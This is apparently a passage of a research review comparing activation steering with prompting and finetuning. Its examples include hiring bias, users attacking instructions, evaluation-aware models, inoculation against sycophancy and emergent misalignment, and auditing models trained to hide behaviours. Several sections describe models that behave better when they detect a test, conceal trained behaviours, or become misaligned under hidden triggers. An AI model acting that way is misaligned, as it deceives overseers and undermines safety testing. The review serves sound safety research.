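Difference-in-means looks quite good in SteerEval, poor in the trait experiment and mixed in the summaries. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers treated losses in output quality. SteerEval's combined score let stronger expression of the target make up for weaker instruction-following. Heyman and Vandeputte required steered text to be as coherent as prompted text, and under that limit difference-in-means could express very little of the trait. The method may be good enough for a developer who wants a broad change of tone and accepts some loss of quality, but matching the quality of prompting will probably require a trained method that edits several layers.

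The benefit of combining steering with a prompt depends less on these choices, but combining them doesn't always help. In Sprejer and colleagues' experiment, the combination changed the 8B model's behaviour more than either method alone. On the 70B model, it changed behaviour less than steering alone, although the answers were more coherent and accurate. The IFEval gains are more convincing because they appeared on all four models and a program scored the answers. A plausible explanation is that the prompt specifies the details, while the vector keeps pushing the model towards the general format throughout the answer.

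But a second black-box component might do as well. On IFEval, the developer could sample several prompted answers and use the format checker to select one. If Phi-3-mini's answers were independent, at least one of four would comply 99% of the time. The real figure would be lower, but best-of-four would only have to exceed 89.8% to beat the prompt with PSR. It would also take four times as much generation, so the prompt with PSR could still be the better choice for a developer with heavy traffic.

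## Where prompting or ordinary training falls short

White-box methods should do best against black-box methods when a model breaks an instruction without any visible sign, or when finetuning itself causes the unwanted behaviour. Steering has worked better than prompting in several such cases, but the experiments often left out a black-box method that might have worked just as well.

### Hiring decisions

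In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether an employer should interview a job applicant. They gave each model the same résumés under different names and pronouns, then measured the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates and between women and men. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to several paragraphs on fairness.

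With a simple prompt, the racial gap was about 2 percentage points or less on all four open models. When the prompt also included a description of the employer from Meta's careers page, the gap rose to as much as 11 points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all leading commercial models at the time, had gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

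The white-box method sets the race and gender content of every activation to a neutral value. At each layer, Karvonen and Marks computed a difference-in-means vector between the two groups, using a synthetic dataset of hiring, credit and similar decisions. They divided each number in it by its standard deviation and scaled the whole to length 1. This gives a direction u. With r₁ and r₂ as the group averages, they change an activation v as follows:

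b = ½·(r₁·u + r₂·u)

v′ = v − (v·u − b)·u

Here v·u measures how far v extends along u. If the two groups average 3 and 1 along u, b is 2, and the edit sets every activation's value along u to 2, whichever group the candidate belongs to. It doesn't change anything at right angles to u. The method does this for race and gender at every layer and token.

The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every realistic test, and usually below 1. The edit also worked on résumés that had no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Before the edit, some models had favoured the résumés that mentioned historically Black colleges by several points.

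The table shows two side effects: the change in accuracy on MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and the change in the share of candidates accepted in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
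| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance mainly to correcting the bias. That can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose by more than the gap between the groups. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to adjust for this increase.

The study shows convincingly that these prompts were unreliable, but it omits some strong alternatives. An employer could delete names and pronouns, or run each résumé under several names and average the probability of "Yes". Either method would remove the direct effect of names, but a model could still infer race from a college, so the college test is the better evidence for the white-box method. The study also doesn't test finetuning, although a developer could train a LoRA adapter so that the model gives the same decision on both versions of a résumé.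 The prompts weren't tuned either, and the main results average over all four instructions, even though some worked better.

### Regular expressions in code

A regular expression is a compact pattern for searching text, such as one that matches any email address. Karvonen, Pai and colleagues tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from using regular expressions in code, because the model used them even when the prompt forbade it. Repeating the instruction just before the model started writing didn't seem to help, though the researchers described this evidence as very circumstantial.

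In *sieve coding* (2024), Karvonen, Pai and colleagues switched off SAE features linked to regular expressions. Setting a feature to zero changes nothing at tokens where it is inactive, so most of the code should stay the same. This prevented regular expressions better than the baselines did. Training the SAEs on a billion tokens of Python code and coding instructions took about nine hours on an A100 GPU. A specialised SAE like this would fit within the invented developer's 24 GPU-hours, but it isn't suitable for general use.

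*Sam Marks's Shortform* gives two reasons for the result. It was hard to collect examples that isolated the use of regular expressions from the rest of the code, which put methods that need labelled data at a disadvantage. SAE features also allowed finer control with fewer side effects. But Marks describes the data problem as more annoying than fundamental, and weakly guesses that someone skilled at generating synthetic data could solve it.

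The strongest missing baseline is resampling. A simple program can recognise most regular expressions, so a developer could check each line as the model writes it and resample any line that contains one. If the prompted model used a regular expression in 30% of its attempts at a line, and the attempts were independent, four in a row would fail less than 1% of the time. Resampling might fail on problems the model can't solve without a regular expression. Running it efficiently takes custom code, but so does editing activations. A developer could also search the billion tokens for programs without regular expressions and finetune on those. SAE steering was a good solution here, but the study doesn't show that it was the best one.

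### Users who attack the instruction

Users can argue against a prompt that forbids a behaviour, or tell the model to ignore the prompt. Wu, Yu and colleagues compared prompting with RePS, which trains a steering vector to suppress a concept as well as to promote it. Steering continued to suppress the concept under attacks that defeated the prompt.

This is an advantage for a developer who expects hostile users. Finetuning shares it to some extent, because users can't edit the weights either, so steering should also have to outperform a model finetuned on examples of the attacks. Steering can also make jailbreaks more successful, as it did when Goyal and Daumé used vectors to reduce unnecessary refusals.

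### Models that behave differently when tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. In *Steering evaluation-aware language models to act like they are deployed* (2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to show a harmless version of this behaviour: it added type hints (labels for the kind of data a variable holds) to its code mainly when it appeared to be in a test. Steering made it write code as it would for real users, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with testing. The researchers computed the steering vector from the model before this training, so they needed no examples of the planted behaviour.

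Prompting is weak here because the model may take "this is not a test" as a sign of a test. But evaluators have other black-box options, such as removing the cue if they know what it is, or deleting passages of the model's written reasoning where it suspects a test, as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with o3. Steering is therefore most valuable when nobody knows the cue and the model doesn't write down its suspicion. It is unclear how well results from a planted habit apply to one that arises in ordinary training.

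### Unwanted lessons from finetuning

Finetuning data can teach a model more than the developer intended. Suppose the developer finetunes an assistant on conversations in which the users happen to be right every time. The assistant may learn the style of the replies, but it may also learn to always agree with users. Cleaning the data could prevent this, but it can be expensive. Two white-box methods instead change what the model learns from the same data.

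Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed the first, preventative steering, in 2025 as a use for their persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. The developer steers the model towards the unwanted trait during finetuning, then removes the vector. This can work because steering lowers the training loss on replies that show the trait. If the model gives a sycophantic reply in the training data a probability of 1%, that reply adds −log 0.01, or 4.6, to the loss, and training changes the weights to reduce it. If the vector has already raised the probability to 95%, the reply adds only 0.05, which leaves little loss for training to reduce.

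Concept ablation finetuning (CAFT), by Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), removes the unwanted concept from the activations during training:

h′ = h − Q·Qᵀ·h

The columns of Q are orthogonal directions of unit length that represent the concept. The formula removes all of them at once, much as RePS removes a single direction. Later layers can't use the removed directions, so training has to reduce the loss in some other way. To choose the directions, researchers compare activations with and without the trait. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each candidate most strongly and decides which candidates match the concept. CAFT therefore relies much more on interpreting the model than preventative steering does.

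Inoculation prompting is a black-box alternative to preventative steering that uses an instruction instead of a vector. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to every training example, then removes it after training. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When each example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the finetuned model often used capitals but answered in English without the instruction. They also added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. This sharply reduced the broad misalignment, but the models still learned the narrow task, such as writing insecure code.

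Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a case close to the invented one. They trained a small Gemma model on arithmetic problems in which the user always proposed the right answer, and the model became more likely to confirm wrong answers too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the same kind of problem. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, so the wording needs testing.

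A useful rule is to choose the instruction that most strongly brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. Across four comparisons, Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 between how strongly an instruction brought out the behaviour and how well the instruction worked. The rule failed on a model without instruction training, because none of the instructions made it cheat on coding tests. White-box methods might help in such cases by supplying a trait that no prompt can bring out.

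### Head-to-head results

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared all three methods in nine experiments on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each training set taught a wanted trait, such as answering in French, together with an unwanted one, such as giving dangerous advice. The researchers scored each trait on a scale where 0 is the model's level before finetuning. For the wanted trait, 1 is the level reached by training on clean data, and for the unwanted trait, it is the level reached by training on the flawed data without any protection.

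On average, neither inoculation prompting nor preventative steering was better on both traits. CAFT did worse, as did a black-box method that penalises changes in the model's answers to ordinary requests. The confidence intervals were wide and the results varied greatly between experiments, so this ranking is tentative. Riché and colleagues also used a different method from the original paper to find the directions for CAFT, which may have affected CAFT's score.

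Three of the experiments used traits that prompts couldn't reliably bring out. In one, the model was trained on French answers encoded with a letter-shifting cipher, and the aim was for it to pick up the French but not the cipher. In another, the unwanted trait was hate speech, which the model refused to produce on request. Inoculation prompting was among the weakest methods, while preventative steering did well in two of the three experiments. Because the two methods share the same principle, this is some of the best evidence that a white-box method can work where its black-box counterpart fails.

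But inoculation adapters, which Riché and colleagues introduced, did well in all three. An inoculation adapter is a LoRA add-on trained only on examples of the unwanted trait. The developer attaches it, keeps it frozen while training a second add-on on the real data, and then discards the first. Every step is ordinary finetuning, so the method counts as black-box. On average it suppressed the unwanted trait strongly, but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting or preventative steering did. Two variants kept more of the wanted trait by adding small trained gates that use the activations to set how much of the adapter to apply at each token. These variants count as combined methods, though using them doesn't require interpreting the activations.

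The adapters' success probably didn't come from tuning. In four experiments, the researchers used the best of three versions of both inoculation prompting and preventative steering, but only one unselected version of the adapters. However, they did little tuning of the steering strength, trying only two values.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that inoculation prompting can also leave the unwanted behaviour hidden until a trigger appears in the prompt. A harmless system prompt that resembles the training instruction may bring the behaviour back, even if it means the opposite. Diluting the bad training data can have the same problem. GPT-4o finetuned on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3% of its answers were misaligned when a system prompt asked for them in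 the form of a Python string.

In three experiments by Riché and colleagues, models trained with inoculation prompts misbehaved when the system prompt negated the original instruction or shared keywords with it. The plain inoculation adapter added no such triggers, perhaps because it is removed before anyone uses the model. A steering vector should avoid them for the same reason, but removal doesn't guarantee this, since one of the gated variants left several visible triggers. Further training may also help. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) takes an inoculated model and trains it to reply to prompts with the training instruction as it does to prompts without it.

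Comparisons should also check for damage beyond the trait, because steering a model towards bad behaviour during training might weaken its refusals. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) has a good design for this. It measures jailbreak success, compliance with unsafe requests and general knowledge at each steering strength, and its baseline is the same finetuning without steering. Models trained with an inoculation prompt instead should be given the same tests.

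### Finding hidden behaviour

A developer has to know about a behaviour before changing it, so researchers have also tested whether white-box tools help to discover what a model does. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) trained 720 versions of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car given ten facts about it, by following a hidden rule. Some models learned to explain their rule faithfully, some learned no explanation, and some learned to give a false one. Another language model saw ten decisions by one of these models, sometimes with the output of one extra tool, and had to predict that model's other decisions.

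| Information used | No explanation | Faithful | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Gradients here measure how strongly each fact in the input affects the decision, and relevance patching refines the same idea. SAE features and circuit tracing, a method meant to map the steps of a computation, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues found that SAE and similar readouts mostly reflected which facts were in the input, while gradients reflected which facts mattered to the decision.

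They also proved a limit on how much a white-box tool can help:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(I/2)

I is the information, in nats, that the tool's output adds about the decision when the predictor has the ten examples, the explanation and the new input. If the explanation states the whole rule, I is zero and no tool can improve on it. Otherwise the limit is loose, since even 0.005 nats would allow a gain of up to 5 points.

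The gains look smaller against a strong black-box baseline. A program that finds simple decision trees consistent with the ten examples and combines their predictions by vote scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three settings. With misleading explanations, it nearly matched relevance patching without using the model's internals. The program had an unusual advantage, however, because it was built on the correct assumption that the hidden rule was a decision tree.

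Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, set a more realistic task. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. Using chat alone, the agent made a correct guess in 35.5% of runs. With each of its three best tools, all black-box, it did so in 52% to 58% of runs. These tools use another language model to write many varied inputs, such as the first words of a reply that the tested model has to continue.

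White-box tools were less consistent. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession, but lowered it by about 4 points on models with the stronger kind. Steering the models towards honesty reduced success to 22.3% overall, partly because steered models confessed to faults they didn't have and misled the agent.

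However, the black-box tools had an advantage because the second model wrote inputs for them, and without it they did no better than chat. Several white-box tools, including the SAEs, used a fixed set of 50 general prompts, so a fairer test would run them on the same varied inputs as the black-box tools. One of the 14 behaviours was deferring to users who are wrong, much like the invented assistant. The agent found it in 17 of 64 runs with chat alone, and in 41 when it could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated black-box auditing tool.

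In both benchmarks, white-box access alone helped little, and most current tools added less than good questions did. Gradients were an exception in Pando, where they helped when the model's own explanations were useless. AuditBench didn't test gradients, so it can't show whether they would help with more realistic behaviours.

### Generalisation from narrow data

Open Philanthropy suggested that steering might change behaviours such as truthfulness and unnecessary refusals across many situations, using only a few examples. The hiring study fits this best. Directions from short synthetic texts reduced bias on real résumés, and directions based on explicit signs of race also worked when a college was the only clue to race. But Karvonen and Marks cite earlier work on smaller models in which edits to race representations only halved the bias and transferred poorly between prompt formats, so their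 own success may depend on the model or the type of edit.

The experiment on evaluation awareness is also encouraging, because the vector came from a model that had not yet learned the behaviour. In the regular-expression study, the SAE needed few labels but a billion tokens of code, so only its labelled data was limited. Pando has the clearest result on the number of examples. With three decisions instead of ten, relevance patching led by about 10 points when explanations were absent or misleading. This tested how well methods predict behaviour, though, and steering might not benefit in the same way.

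Finetuning also generalised well in the one case where researchers tested this directly. Riché and colleagues trained some inoculation adapters on the same kind of conversations as the main task and others on unrelated ones. Both kinds suppressed the unwanted trait about equally well, so the adapters had learned something much broader than their examples. In Yang and colleagues' AxBench retest, the benefits of LoRA and prompting also carried over to other languages much better than those of difference-in-means.

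There is therefore decent evidence that white-box methods can generalise from narrow data, but little evidence that they generalise better than finetuning. A good test would be to train a LoRA adapter on the hiring study's synthetic texts, with matching decisions for both groups, and see whether it also removes the bias on real résumés and the preference for particular colleges.
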